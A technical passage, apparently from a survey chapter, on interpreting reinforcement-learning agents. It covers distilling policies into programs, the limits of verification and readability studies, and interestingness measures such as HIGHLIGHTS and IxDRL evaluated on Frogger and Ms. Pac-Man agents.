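*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* describes an experiment in which the oracle's reasons are known, because the oracle was a human expert's rule for fertilising maize. As the paper presents it, the rule applies set amounts of fertiliser at 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. INTERPRETER distilled the rule into a program that reproduced every action and earned the same average return. But only two of the program's five tests involve the number of days since planting, and the other three compare nitrogen with grain weight, growth stage and biomass. An agricultural expert confirmed that the program's important features made sense for growing maize, so the program was plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, even though it was not the rule that the oracle followed.

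### Proofs about the program

Formal verification checks a property in every state of a specified region, including states that no rollout has reached. Bastani and colleagues used it to prove that their repaired Pong tree never loses. That proof holds for the tree, and whether such a proof also holds for the network depends on where the two differ.

It is easy to prove that the corridor program "If g = 1, then jump, else walk" never walks into a gap, with the light on or off. The program also fits the light agent perfectly in training, but that agent usually walks into the gap when the light fails, so the proof about the program does not guarantee that the network will avoid gaps.

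A safety proof for the program applies to the network only if we can bound the difference between them in every state that matters. An average over sampled states is not enough, because the few disagreements may be the unsafe actions. With continuous actions, it is enough to show that the two actions never differ by more than δ and that the program would stay safe even if each of its actions were off by up to δ. Discrete actions have no small differences to tolerate, so the simplest guarantee is exact agreement in every state that the program can reach from any permitted start. The network then stays within those states too.

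Xiang and Shao (2023), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems*, compute a bound of this kind, a guaranteed limit on how far a network's outputs can be from those of a smaller network. They then use the smaller network to work out which states the original system can reach. This made verification much faster in a test on adaptive cruise control, but the smaller model is still a neural network, so it is no easier to read.

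*Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) converts a network into a decision tree that always picks the same action as the network. A ReLU neuron is either off, with an output of zero, or on, and once we know which neurons are on, the rest of the calculation is a linear formula. The tree first tests which neurons are on and then which action has the highest score, and the algorithm prunes branches that no input can reach. Anything proved about the tree's behaviour also holds for the network, so the tree doesn't have to replace it. Verifying the tree was up to 21 times faster than verifying the network on one simple control task and twice as fast on another.

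Converting the network's weights into a program makes the program harder to read, because each test is a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights calculated from the network's. But working from the weights has an advantage over copying behaviour. For the corridor agents, such a conversion would show that the gap agent prefers to jump when g is below 1.5 and the light agent prefers to jump when p is above 0.5.

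Farooq and Iqbal connect their trees to the networks statistically. They translated the trees into models for PRISM, a tool that computes the probability of events such as collisions, and checked 18 properties, of which 16 held. The computed probability of a collision was 0.3%, below their limit of 1%. They then simulated the original networks many times and found that the safety figures differed from the computed ones by less than 0.6 percentage points. The simulations are good evidence that drones flown by the networks rarely collide in the simulated environment. But because the simulations measure the networks directly, the formal check adds little for someone who intends to fly the drones with the networks.

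One can also verify the network itself. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes tools that take a trained policy and a safety property and return a counterexample, a guarantee about the reachable states, or a list of unsafe regions. Farooq and Iqbal don't verify the network because the problem is NP-hard (no known method is fast in every case) and because the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of drones. Verification is feasible for small tasks. In the taxi experiment, Gross and colleagues computed each network's action in every reachable state, so they didn't need a substitute for the network.

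### Can people read the programs?

Papers on programmatic policies often show an example policy and call it interpretable. Bashir and colleagues complained in 2023 that nobody had tested such claims systematically. They also pointed out that a neural network is a program in a suitable language, so being a program does not by itself make a policy readable.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, wanted to compare policies without human readers. They used computing time per action as a proxy for the effort of working out a single action by hand, and the policy's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. Both measures depend on how the code is written, so they first "unfolded" every policy into plain Python, with each operation written out in sequence. Without this step, policies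 of the same class got almost the same score even when their sizes were very different.

They tested four classes of policy in 15 variants.

| Policy class | How it picks an action | Sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Weighted sums of the state variables | One, fixed by the task |
| Decision tree | Tests on one variable at a time | 4, 8, 16, 64 and 128 nodes |
| Oblique decision tree | Tests on combinations of variables | 4, 8, 16, 64 and 128 nodes |
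| Small neural network | Layers of ReLU neurons | 2×2, 4×4, 8×8 and 16×16 |

The oracles were publicly available networks for 16 tasks: eight classic control problems, such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft, four simulated robots, and four Atari games. In the Atari games, the policies received the positions of objects instead of pixels. Kohler and colleagues distilled the oracles into roughly 40,000 policies using plain imitation, DAgger, and VIPER (a weighted version of DAgger). About 35,000 policies were for classic control and only 400 for Atari, so the Atari results are based on much less data.

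The distilled policies almost always matched their oracles on classic control, but on average they did worse than their oracles on the robots and the Atari games. Kohler and colleagues then compared reward with readability for the best policy of each class on each task, using computing time and size in bytes as stand-ins for readability. No class gave the best trade-off on every task. A small neural network did best by both stand-ins on the spacecraft task, LunarLander, and a tree did in Pong. The stand-ins ranked the classes differently. Trees took less computing time than neural networks, because a tree runs only one of its branches for each action, but a neural network could be smaller in bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

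On LunarLander, policies could become simpler up to a point without earning less reward, and in Pong only fairly simple policies succeeded. How readable a good policy could be depended most on the number of state variables. Readable policies could solve Pong (20 variables) and the running robot HalfCheetah (17), but no policy reached the target score in the submarine game Seaquest (180).

Kohler and colleagues defend their stand-ins by showing that these lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, for instance that trees are easier to understand than models built from equations. This support is indirect, and the stand-ins don't account for what the variables mean. A test on "ball height" takes as long to compute as a test on "variable 17" but is much easier for a person to follow. They also selected policies by reward rather than by agreement with the oracle, so a policy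 with an excellent trade-off may still be a poor description of the network it came from.

In earlier work, Bashir and colleagues used language models to explain programs and reconstruct them from the explanations. One model explains a program in everyday language, without programming terms or a line-by-line account. A second model checks the explanation for jargon. A third model writes a new program from the explanation alone. The LINT score measures how closely the new program's behaviour matches the original's, using the best of five attempts.

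All three models were instances of GPT-4. To test the score, Bashir and colleagues made programs harder to read. For ten standard programming problems, the system rebuilt every ordinary program correctly but none of the versions taken from a contest for unreadable code. They also padded 20 MicroRTS programs written by a search algorithm with lines that did not change what the programs did.

| Program compared with the original | Same actions | Same match results |
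|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt from an explanation of the original | 94.0% | 84.0% |
| Rebuilt after 10 useless lines were added | 86.6% | 70.5% |
| Rebuilt after 23 useless lines were added | 73.2% | 49.0% |
| Another program chosen at random | 73.3% | 61.5% |

With 23 useless lines added, the rebuilt programs resembled the originals no more than a random program did. The score falls as code gets messier, but no human readers took part, so it is unknown whether people start to struggle at the same point. Bashir and colleagues warn that a language model may know more about strategy games than the intended reader, and they still regard user studies as the gold standard. A model stronger than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, would probably rebuild more of the padded programs, raising the score even though the programs were no easier for people to understand.

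*Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) recruited 231 participants online and showed them a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane highway. Each participant saw the car's policy in one of four formats: a decision tree, a paragraph of text generated from the tree, a simplified and better laid-out version of that text, or a program of if-else statements. All four contained the same information, taken from a three-level tree that a person had specified. Every explanation was therefore perfectly faithful, and the study tested only how well people could use it.

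Participants watched four short clips and predicted what the car would do next, first without the explanation and then with it. With the explanation, people who had the tree got an estimated 1.1 to 1.3 more predictions right out of four than people who had either text. On a score that also counted confidence, people who had the tree and people who had the program both did better than people who had the simplified text. Yet participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program, and they rated the program as harder to use than any other format. The format had no significant effect on trust.

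Only 46 participants reported any experience with computer science. Participants with more experience did better with trees and programs relative to text, so the results may understate how well programmers would do with a program. The policy was also tiny. Its tree had three levels, while Farooq and Iqbal's trees have about 1,800 tests each, so success with it is little evidence that anyone could use a tree of that size.

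People did not prefer the format that helped them most, so studies that collect only ratings are weak evidence of understanding. In the user study in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, 19 machine-learning practitioners rated Pong policies from four systems. INTERPRETER came first on every measure, but the study measured the practitioners' opinions of the policies, not how well they could predict the policies' behaviour.

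### Concepts that come from the language

A person usually chooses the readable primitives that a readable program is built from, so its concepts come from the programming language, and the network may not use them. Suppose the corridor language had a primitive called "danger", which is 1 if there is a gap one step away or the light is on. The program "If danger, then jump" reproduces the preferred actions of both agents in training. It is easier to read than a rule about g or p, but neither agent computes anything like "danger".

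Hand-designed features can greatly raise fidelity. Farooq and Iqbal's trees agreed with the drone networks 78.2% of the time with raw observations of position, velocity and nearby objects, and 97.9% of the time with 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target. The increase is some evidence that the networks' actions depend on something related to these features. But part of it may come from 20 features that describe messages between drones, which the networks also receive and the raw observations leave out. Part may also arise because a tree that tests one coordinate at a time needs many branches to approximate a distance. Giving the tree that distance directly helps it whether or not the network computes one.

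Al-Tamari and Kadour gave their tree a feature called "Pole Urgency", the pole's angle plus a constant times its angular velocity. They took the idea from a standard type of controller in engineering, then observed that the tree's decision boundaries resembled those of another textbook controller. The resemblance is due in large part to the feature they supplied. Finding out whether the network combines angle and velocity in the same way would require a separate test.

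Two primitives can also be so closely correlated that the choice between them is almost arbitrary. One of the six tests in INTERPRETER's Pong program uses the opponent's vertical position, which has a 99.9% correlation with the ball's. Replacing the opponent's position with the ball's made no difference to performance in the normal game. So although the program depends on the opponent's position, this is weak evidence that the network does, because a program that used the ball's position would have fitted almost equally well.

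Missing primitives cause the opposite problem, as when the corridor language leaves out the light. In Seaquest, the player has to watch an oxygen gauge. If the list of objects omits the gauge, no program can show that the network reacts to low oxygen.

### Replacing the network

Many researchers who distil programs would say they never aimed to describe the network. Al-Tamari and Kadour, for example, set out to replace their network with the tree. A proof about the program then applies to the system in use, and it may even be better if the program disagrees with the network, as when the racing programs finished laps on which the network crashed.

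Replacing the network with a program also lets people correct the policy by hand. Seaquest awards no points for picking up a diver, so agents trained on the score rarely bring divers to the surface. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, adding one line to the program raised the share of cases in which it rescued at least one diver from 18.6% to 98.5%.

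The reply is sound, but it applies only where a program performs well enough to replace the network. INTERPRETER's programs matched their oracles on two simulated robots but failed to control two others, Walker2d and Hopper. For those two, the network has to stay in use, so editing the program does not change what the robot does. An engineer who notices a fault in the program has to check whether the network shares it and, if so, correct the network itself, for example by retraining.

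## How do statistics pick out the telling moments in an agent's behaviour?

An engineer who has to keep the network in use can study it directly by recording rollouts and watching them, but there is far too much to watch. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) trained agents to play Frogger, a game in which the player guides frogs across a busy road and then across a river on floating logs. After training, they recorded 2,000 games per agent. Their best agent's games averaged 288 steps, so watching them all at the speed of their videos, about four steps a second, would take roughly 38 hours. Most of the videos they made for viewers lasted about 20 seconds.

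A random 20-second clip would mostly show routine play, and the first 20 seconds would show only how games begin. Researchers therefore compute an interestingness measure, a number for each step of the recording, and show the steps where it is unusually high or low. A clip chosen this way shows what the network did, whereas a distilled program can give a different action. The clip can still mislead through what it omits, and viewers have to work out for themselves why the agent acted as it did.

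### HIGHLIGHTS: choices with a lot at stake

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, presented an algorithm that looks for states in which the choice of action matters most. They define the importance of a state as

I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a)

The importance of a choice is the difference in expected return between the best and the worst action, as estimated by the agent's own Q-values. For example, when driving in a city, whether to turn now is unimportant if the next turning leads to the same place at about the same time. Whether to leave a motorway is important, because missing the exit can cause a long delay.

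The measure comes from research on agents that teach other agents, where the teacher uses it to decide when to give advice. For an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, the importance of a state equals the weight VIPER gives that state.

A single frame means little without its context, so HIGHLIGHTS shows short clips. The user sets a budget of k clips, each containing l consecutive states and the actions taken in them. The algorithm then runs the agent and keeps a list of the best clips so far. At each step it does the following:

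1. Compute I(s) for the current state.
2. If the list has fewer than k clips, or if I(s) is higher than the lowest importance on the list, reserve a place for s. If the list is full, remove the clip with the lowest importance.
3. Record a few more steps, so that the clip shows what happened next, and save it.
4. Consider no new states until a fixed number of steps has passed since s, so that clips do not overlap.

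Amir and Amir applied this to agents playing Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze while chased by ghosts. The algorithm ran 50 games and kept 5 clips at least 50 steps apart. Each 40-state clip contained the important state, the 29 before it and the 10 after it. Important states include those where a ghost is very close and those where Ms. Pac-Man can eat a power pellet, which makes the ghosts edible for a while.

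HIGHLIGHTS selects states while the agent is playing, which saves memory and allows it to run during training. But it has to accept or reject each state before the next one arrives. Suppose the lowest importance on a full list is 5, and a ghost closes in over 20 steps while the importance rises steadily from 4 to 30. The algorithm adds a state to the list as soon as the importance passes 5, then considers no new states for 50 steps. The clip ends 10 steps after the added state, before the most dangerous moment, and is stored with an importance of little more than 5, so another clip can easily replace it. Amir and Amir note that the algorithm could also work on stored recordings, where it could find the peak first and cut the clip around it.

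Another problem is that the most important moments in a game may all be alike. Amir and Amir's variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares the importance of each new state only with that of the most similar state on the list. Suppose the list contains four narrow escapes from ghosts, each with an importance of at least 30, and one power pellet with an importance of 12. If the agent then makes another escape with an importance of 29, the basic algorithm replaces the power pellet with a fifth escape. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the new escape with the most similar old one, which is more important, and so keeps the power pellet. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV needs a measure of the distance between states, which is easy to choose when states are lists of numbers but harder when they are images.

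### Where importance can mislead

The importance formula includes the worst available action even if the agent would never take it. A car can swerve into a barrier at almost any moment, so nearly every state on a motorway has one disastrous option and a high importance. Amir and Amir acknowledge that the measure may make little sense when there are many actions, and suggest using the variance of the Q-values instead.

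They also point out that Q-values are the agent's own estimates. A poorly trained agent may give all actions similar values in a state that a person would consider critical, and the summary will leave that state out. This is a serious weakness for finding faults, because an agent is likely to make bad mistakes in states where its estimates are wrong. Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance scores of several agents, which would help if the agents misjudge different states.

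A summary of extreme moments does not show how common they are. Five narrow escapes could come from five different games or all from one bad game, and viewers may give them too much weight either way. Amir and Amir therefore want future summaries to convey how likely each situation is. They also suggest that people comparing two agents might learn more from states where the agents act differently than from a separate summary of each.

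### Interestingness elements

A state can be worth looking at for reasons other than how much depends on the choice made there. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning through Introspection* (Sequeira, Yeh and Gervasio, 2019) proposed a set of such reasons, called interestingness elements, at three levels: features of the task, features of the agent's behaviour in it, and combinations of the two. The 2020 paper developed this framework and turned four groups of elements into videos.

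While the agent plays, the system counts how many times it visits state s, n(s); takes action a there, n(s, a); and reaches state s′ as a result, n(s, a, s′). The ratio n(s, a)/n(s) estimates how often the agent chooses a in s, and n(s, a, s′)/n(s, a) estimates how often that action leads to s′. The values V and Q come instead from the agent's learning algorithm.

| Element | Data needed | How the system finds it | What the clip shows |
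|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and infrequent situations | Visit counts | States with the most or fewest visits | Typical behaviour, or a rare event |
| Certain and uncertain executions | Action counts | States where the agent's actions vary least or most | A settled choice, or one the agent makes differently from visit to visit |
| Maxima and minima | V and transition counts | States whose value is at least as high, or at least as low, as that of every state seen to follow | A favourable or an adverse situation |
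| Likely sequences to maxima | V, action counts and transition counts | A likely path from a minimum to a valuable maximum | The agent getting from a bad position to a good one |

To measure how much the agent's actions vary in a state, Sequeira and Gervasio use normalised entropy, also called evenness:

ξ(s) = −Σ_a p(a)·ln p(a) / ln N

Here p(a) is the proportion of visits on which the agent took action a, and N is the number of actions. The result, ξ, is 0 if the agent always does the same thing and 1 if it takes every action equally often. A Frogger agent has four moves, so if it goes north on half its visits and east on the other half, ξ = ln 2/ln 4 = 0.5. In Frogger, Sequeira and Gervasio counted a state as certain if ξ was at most 0.1 and as uncertain if it was at least 0.85.

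Maxima and minima often match a person's idea of good and bad moments, but not always. For the best Frogger agent, the maxima were moments when the frog sat on a log facing a lilypad, its goal. The minima included the start of each new attempt, when a frog appears at the bottom of the screen. A new attempt begins after a frog reaches a lilypad as well as after one dies, so a minimum can follow a success.

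For the sequences, the system builds a map of the states the agent visited, with a link for each observed transition. It searches for the most likely path from a minimum to each maximum, using a variant of Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method. It picks the path with the highest product of likelihood and final value. The clip can be up to 80 steps long, so it shows more of the agent's strategy than a clip of one moment.

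The framework has other elements that Sequeira and Gervasio did not use in their videos. Reward outliers are actions that bring unusually high or low rewards. Prediction outliers are actions whose results the agent's values predict unusually badly or unusually well. Ancient situations are states that the agent met early on but has not visited for a long time, perhaps because it learned to avoid them. Contradictory values occur where the agent's values for the available actions are out of proportion to the immediate rewards, for example when it gives up a reward now for a larger one later.

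Another element, contradictory goals, requires a list of goals from the agent's designer. The system reports any maximum that is not on the list, which in Frogger means any maximum without a lilypad directly ahead. Most of the other elements describe what the agent does and values, but this one can show that the agent values something its designer did not intend.

For the videos, each clip of a single moment lasted 21 steps: the moment itself and the 10 steps on either side. Sequeira and Gervasio added a fade at the start and end because, in a fast game, viewers could not always tell which moment the clip was meant to show. When there are more candidates than the budget allows, the system keeps the set of clips with the highest value of

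(largest distance between any two clips) × (smallest distance between any two clips)

In Frogger, the distance is the difference in game score. Suppose the system can keep three of four clips, taken from moments with scores of 0, 2, 50 and 100. With distances divided by 100, the set {0, 50, 100} gets 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and {2, 50, 100} gets 0.98 × 0.48, or about 0.47. A set that contains both 0 and 2 gets at most 0.02. The system therefore keeps the clips at 0, 50 and 100, which come from different stages of the game.

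Sequeira and Gervasio collected the counts from 2,000 training games and 2,000 test games, though they took clips only from the test games. They included the training games to preserve traces of situations that had been hard to learn. But an agent tries many actions while it learns, so a state can count as uncertain even if the trained agent always does the same thing there. Counts from the test games alone would be better for explaining the trained policy.

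Counting also works only if states recur. The Frogger agents sensed one of six things, such as a car or a log, in each of four directions, and some states occurred more than 15,000 times. An agent that receives camera images may never see exactly the same state twice. Almost every state would then have a count of one, and the frequency elements could not distinguish common states from rare ones.

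### IxDRL: measures for deep networks

In *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022) replaced the counts with quantities that a deep agent's networks produce in any state, including a new one. They described five measures. The IxDRL toolkit, presented in *IXDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023), has seven. Each measure gives one number per step, intended to lie between −1 and 1.

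| Measure | What the agent has to provide | High when |
|---|---|---|
| Value | A value function | The expected return is near the highest in the recordings |
| Goal conduciveness | A value function | The expected return is rising |
| Incongruity | A value function and the rewards | The last step went better than expected |
| Confidence | Action probabilities | The policy strongly prefers one action |
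| Riskiness | Q-values, or else action probabilities | The best action is worth much more than the worst |
| Stochasticity | A distribution over returns for each action | The return could take many different values |
| Familiarity | An ensemble of models that predict the next state | The models agree |

To compute value, the toolkit first rescales V so that the lowest estimate in all the recordings becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. With V̄ for the rescaled value, the measure is

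Value(t) = 2·V̄(s_t) − 1

A score of 1 marks the point where the agent's prospects were best in these recordings, though they may still have been poor. Even an agent that loses every game has such a point, so the scores can't be used to tell which of two agents is better. The rescaling also requires the whole set of recordings. Sequeira and Gervasio want the measures to work while the agent is acting, but this one would then need a range from earlier runs.

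Goal conduciveness measures how quickly the rescaled value is changing:

Goal conduciveness(t) = sin(arctan(100 · dV̄/dt))

The toolkit estimates the slope dV̄/dt from the values at three successive steps, multiplies it by 100, and takes the sine of the arctangent, which keeps the score between −1 and 1. Sequeira and Gervasio look for falling values and sudden jumps, which may indicate that something unexpected has happened. The factor of 100 makes the score very sensitive to small changes but poor at distinguishing large ones. A fall in V̄ of 0.01 per step already gives −0.71, while a fall of 0.05 gives −0.98 and a fall of 0.5 gives almost exactly −1.

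Incongruity is the temporal-difference error, a quantity that many training algorithms use to update the value function:

Incongruity(t) = r_t + γ·V(s_t) − V(s_{t−1})

In this formula, r_t is the reward for the step from s_{t−1} to s_t. Before the step, the agent's estimate of its return was V(s_{t−1}). After the step, the estimate is r_t plus the discounted value of s_t. If V falls from 6 to 2 with no reward and γ = 1, incongruity is −4. The toolkit divides the result by the range of rewards in the task, but it can still fall outside −1 to 1 because the expected return can change by more than any single reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, the example still gives −4.

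Confidence uses the same normalised entropy as the Frogger study, but computes it from the policy's action probabilities instead of counts:

Confidence(t) = 1 − 2J, where J = −Σ_a π(a | s_t)·log π(a | s_t) / log n

Here n is the number of actions. The score is 1 when one action has all the probability and −1 when all the actions are equally likely. For continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint, the toolkit uses a different formula to measure how widely the probability is spread.

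Riskiness is ideally the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values, which is the same as importance in HIGHLIGHTS. Some algorithms train the action probabilities directly and learn no Q-values. For these, Sequeira and Gervasio use

Riskiness(t) = 2·(p₁ − p₂) − 1

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely actions. They expect this to be close to confidence in most states, but hope that it may also reveal states in which one action is much less likely than all the others. The formula is unsuited to that purpose, because with three or more actions the least likely one does not appear in it. If three of four actions each have a probability of 1/3 and the other has 0, riskiness is −1, its lowest possible score. This version is best read as a second measure of confidence, since it contains no information about how much is at stake.

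Stochasticity requires distributional reinforcement learning, in which the agent estimates the probabilities of different returns and not just their average. For example, the toolkit's test agent for Breakout, a bat-and-ball game, had a probability for each of 51 possible returns between −10 and 10, for every action. The toolkit summarises the spread of such a distribution with Leik's index:

D = 2·Σ_k d_k / (K − 1)

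K is the number of possible returns. If c_k is the probability that the return is no higher than the k-th lowest value, then d_k is c_k or 1 − c_k, whichever is smaller. D is 0 if one return is certain, about 0.5 if all returns are equally likely, and 1 if the probability is split equally between the lowest and the highest. Stochasticity is then the average over the actions of

1 − 4·|D − 0.5|

This score is highest when D = 0.5, so an even chance of the best and worst possible returns scores −1, the same as a certain return. D itself would be better for finding such all-or-nothing gambles.

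Familiarity requires an ensemble, a group of models that each predict the next state from the current state and action. Each model learns from a different random sample of the agent's experience. The models tend to agree where they have plenty of data, while in places with little data their predictions are more likely to differ. With K now standing for the number of models, the measure is

Familiarity(t) = 1 − (2/K²)·Σ_{i,j} d(ŝ_i, ŝ_j)

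where ŝ_i is the next state that model i predicts and d is a distance between 0 and 1. Identical predictions give a score of 1.

Sequeira and Gervasio tried the toolkit on three agents. They could compute all seven measures for a one-legged hopping robot, because its training algorithm learned an ensemble of models. The Breakout agent had no ensemble, so they could not compute its familiarity score. They could compute neither familiarity nor stochasticity for an agent that commanded troops in the strategy game StarCraft II. Some measures yield several numbers per step, since an agent may choose several actions at once. The robot has three joints, so it has three confidence scores and their average.

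### Three meanings of "uncertain"

Confidence, stochasticity and familiarity all concern uncertainty, but they measure different things, and it matters which one is behind an agent's behaviour.

Low confidence means the policy has no strong preference among the actions. The agent may not have learned what to do, or the choice may not matter. Sequeira and Gervasio found that the hopping robot was least confident about its foot joint in mid-air, when moving the foot has little effect. Importance helps separate the two cases. Low confidence is harmless if all the actions have similar Q-values, but it deserves attention if one of them is much worse than the rest.

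Stochasticity is meant to measure aleatoric uncertainty, which is chance in the environment that training can't reduce. However, an agent's distribution over returns also reflects everything it cannot see and any randomness in its own later actions. In the Breakout tests, stochasticity was highest in a group of 70 rollouts with identical lengths and scores, so chance in the game is unlikely to be the reason. In these rollouts, the ball was bouncing above the wall and breaking bricks, and the paddle had no influence on it. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that the agent was receiving different rewards in what looked to it like the same situation.

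Familiarity concerns epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. More experience reduces it, so low familiarity is a good reason to train the agent further in that part of the environment. High familiarity is less conclusive, because models with similar designs and overlapping data can all make the same mistake.

An agent can be uncertain in one of these ways and not in the others. An experienced roulette player knows the game but cannot predict the next number, and has no reason to prefer one number to another. A driver who has only driven on the right may confidently take the wrong lane on a first visit to Britain. The driver lacks experience of the road, though nothing about it is random. The driver's case is more dangerous for an agent, because a policy network produces action probabilities for any input and may strongly favour one action in a state unlike anything in its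 training.

### The same clips for both corridor agents

Suppose one gap remains in the corridor. Finishing gives a reward of 10, falling into the gap gives −10 and ends the episode, and a needless jump gives −1. Rewards are not discounted, and each agent always takes its more probable action. Far from the gap, walking leads to a return of 10, and one needless jump reduces this to 9. Right before the gap, jumping leads to a return of 10 and walking to −10.

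| | Gap ahead (g = 1), light on | Gap further off (g = 3), light off |
|---|---|---|
| Q for jumping | 10 | 9 |
| Q for walking | −10 | 10 |
| Importance | 20 | 1 |
| Probability of the preferred action | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Confidence as 1 − J | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| IxDRL's confidence, 1 − 2J | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| IxDRL's riskiness from action probabilities | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Importance singles out the gap, and HIGHLIGHTS would choose the clip of what the agent does there, which is the one a viewer should see if they can watch only one. Confidence and the riskiness computed from action probabilities don't single out any moment, because each has the same value in both situations, as do VIPER's log-probability weights.

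Every number in the table is the same for the gap agent and the light agent, so HIGHLIGHTS produces the same clips for both, each showing an agent jumping over a gap with the light on. The interestingness elements don't distinguish the agents either. A gap with a failed light would be a very revealing infrequent situation, but it has a count of zero, so no system can extract a clip of it.

If the light fails in one test rollout, the light agent walks into the gap with the same confidence of 0.47 that it has everywhere else.

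HIGHLIGHTS might not show this fall, because it calculates importance from the agent's own estimates of the Q-values, and the light agent's estimates might also depend on the light. With the light off, the estimates would then be 10 for walking and 9 for jumping, as if there were no gap. The importance would be only 1, so HIGHLIGHTS would leave out the one moment that reveals the difference between the agents. The true Q-values still differ by 20, so the fall would be among the most important moments if HIGHLIGHTS used those instead.

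Incongruity would detect the fall even with these mistaken estimates. The agent's expected return was 10 and it received −10. Dividing the difference of −20 by the range of rewards gives −1. The signal comes too late to prevent the fall, but it would help an engineer find a single fall among thousands of recorded episodes.

If an ensemble of models trained on the agents' experience disagreed about what happens at a gap with the light off, familiarity might give a warning one step earlier. It would give the same warning for the gap agent, which jumps safely, because the two agents had the same experience in training.

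## Do these statistics reveal what an agent can and cannot do?

Interestingness measures are useful if they help people learn something true about the agent. Researchers can test this with agents whose strengths and faults they already know. In their 2020 study, Sequeira and Gervasio trained three such agents to play Frogger and asked people to judge them from short videos.

### Three Frogger agents with known faults

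The first agent, Optimised, could see cars at a moderate distance, which Sequeira and Gervasio had tuned until the agent played well. High-vision could see cars more than twice as far away, which made it cautious on the road, and it often used up its 100 moves before finishing a level. Fear-water saw as well as Optimised but received −10,000 for dying in the river, while the others received −200. Reaching a lilypad earned only 5,000, so Fear-water stayed out of the river and never reached one. Each agent then played 2,000 test games with three lives per game.

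| | Optimised | High-vision | Fear-water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average level reached | 4.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Lives lost in the river | 2,395 | 411 | 0 |
| Lives lost to cars | 1,051 | 888 | 3,604 |
| Lives lost by running out of moves | 14 | 3,027 | 2,396 |

The study recruited 82 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of 77, excluding those who did badly in a quiz on the rules or finished implausibly fast. Of the 11 kinds of summary, six each had four clips of a single interestingness element, such as frequent situations or minima (low points in the agent's expected return). Three mixed two clips from each end of a scale, one had a clip of each of the six elements, and one was a single sequence from a minimum to a maximum.

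Each participant saw six of the 11 kinds, chosen at random, and watched all three agents side by side for each kind. The videos hid the level and the number of lives left. The instructions called the agents "players" and presented them as new each time, so that participants would judge each set of videos independently.

Participants then marked the regions of the screen where each agent spent most time and where it needed practice. They also rated, from 1 to 5, whether it could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help. Sequeira and Gervasio compared the answers with the test games using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions match and 1 when they do not overlap. In the table below, the first column of scores averages over the three agents, and the other two measure how well people judged the agents relative to one another.

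| Clips shown | Where the agents spend time | Which agents reach high levels | Which agents need help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent situations | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent situations | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Two of each | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Maxima | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Minima | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Two of each | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Certain executions | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Uncertain executions | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
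| Two of each | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| One of each element | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One sequence | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

People who watched clips of frequent situations judged accurately how far the agents could get but badly misjudged how much help they needed. Those who watched clips of infrequent situations did the reverse, and those who watched two clips of each kind judged both well. People who watched only clips of minima underrated Optimised and thought Fear-water's weaknesses were much like those of the other two agents.

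The kind of clip accounted for 32% to 40% of the variation in people's ranked ratings of Optimised and High-vision (an epsilon-squared of 0.32 to 0.40), but only 7% for Fear-water. Sequeira and Gervasio think Fear-water's behaviour was too monotonous for different elements to pick out different things.

They conclude that no single kind of clip works for every agent and every question, and they favour showing both ends of a scale. They also rate the summary with one clip of each element as poor, and suggest that its variety confused people. The scores only partly support this, because that summary came second of the 11 at conveying where the agents spent their time. People were least confident after watching it and most confident after watching the single sequence, which did well considering that it lasted at most 20 seconds.

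Small differences in the table may be due to chance. About 42 people watched each kind of summary, and the significance tests checked whether people's answers differed between kinds of clip, but not whether one kind led to more accurate answers.

Some of the apparent misjudgements of Fear-water also come from how answers were scored. For the question about practice, the right answer was the region where an agent died most, excluding lives lost by running out of moves. Fear-water never died in the river, so anyone who said it needed practice there was marked wrong. Yet Sequeira and Gervasio say its main difficulty was jumping onto the logs in the river. The same rule excluded 70% of the lives High-vision lost.

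Another score, the Hellinger distance, compared participants' ratings of each agent with the agent's results. For Fear-water it was 0.98 or 0.99, whichever clips participants saw. Fear-water lost all three lives on level 1 in every game, so its results had no spread. The distance between a single point and a spread of ratings is always close to 1, so any disagreement among participants would have produced this score.

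No group in the study watched randomly chosen clips or saw plain statistics, so the study compares the elements only with one another. An engineer could answer most of the questions directly from the table of levels and lost lives, which would be available as soon as the test games were over. Clips are more useful for finding faults that nobody has thought to count.

### Do highlights beat ordinary clips?

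Amir and Amir (2018) tested their HIGHLIGHTS summaries, which show the choices with the most at stake, by asking people to watch clips of Ms. Pac-Man agents of differing ability and choose one to play on their behalf. People picked the better agent significantly more often after watching HIGHLIGHTS clips than after random clips or the first clips of play, and they rated the HIGHLIGHTS clips as more helpful. A variant that avoids similar clips improved their choices further. However, an average score would also have identified the better agent.

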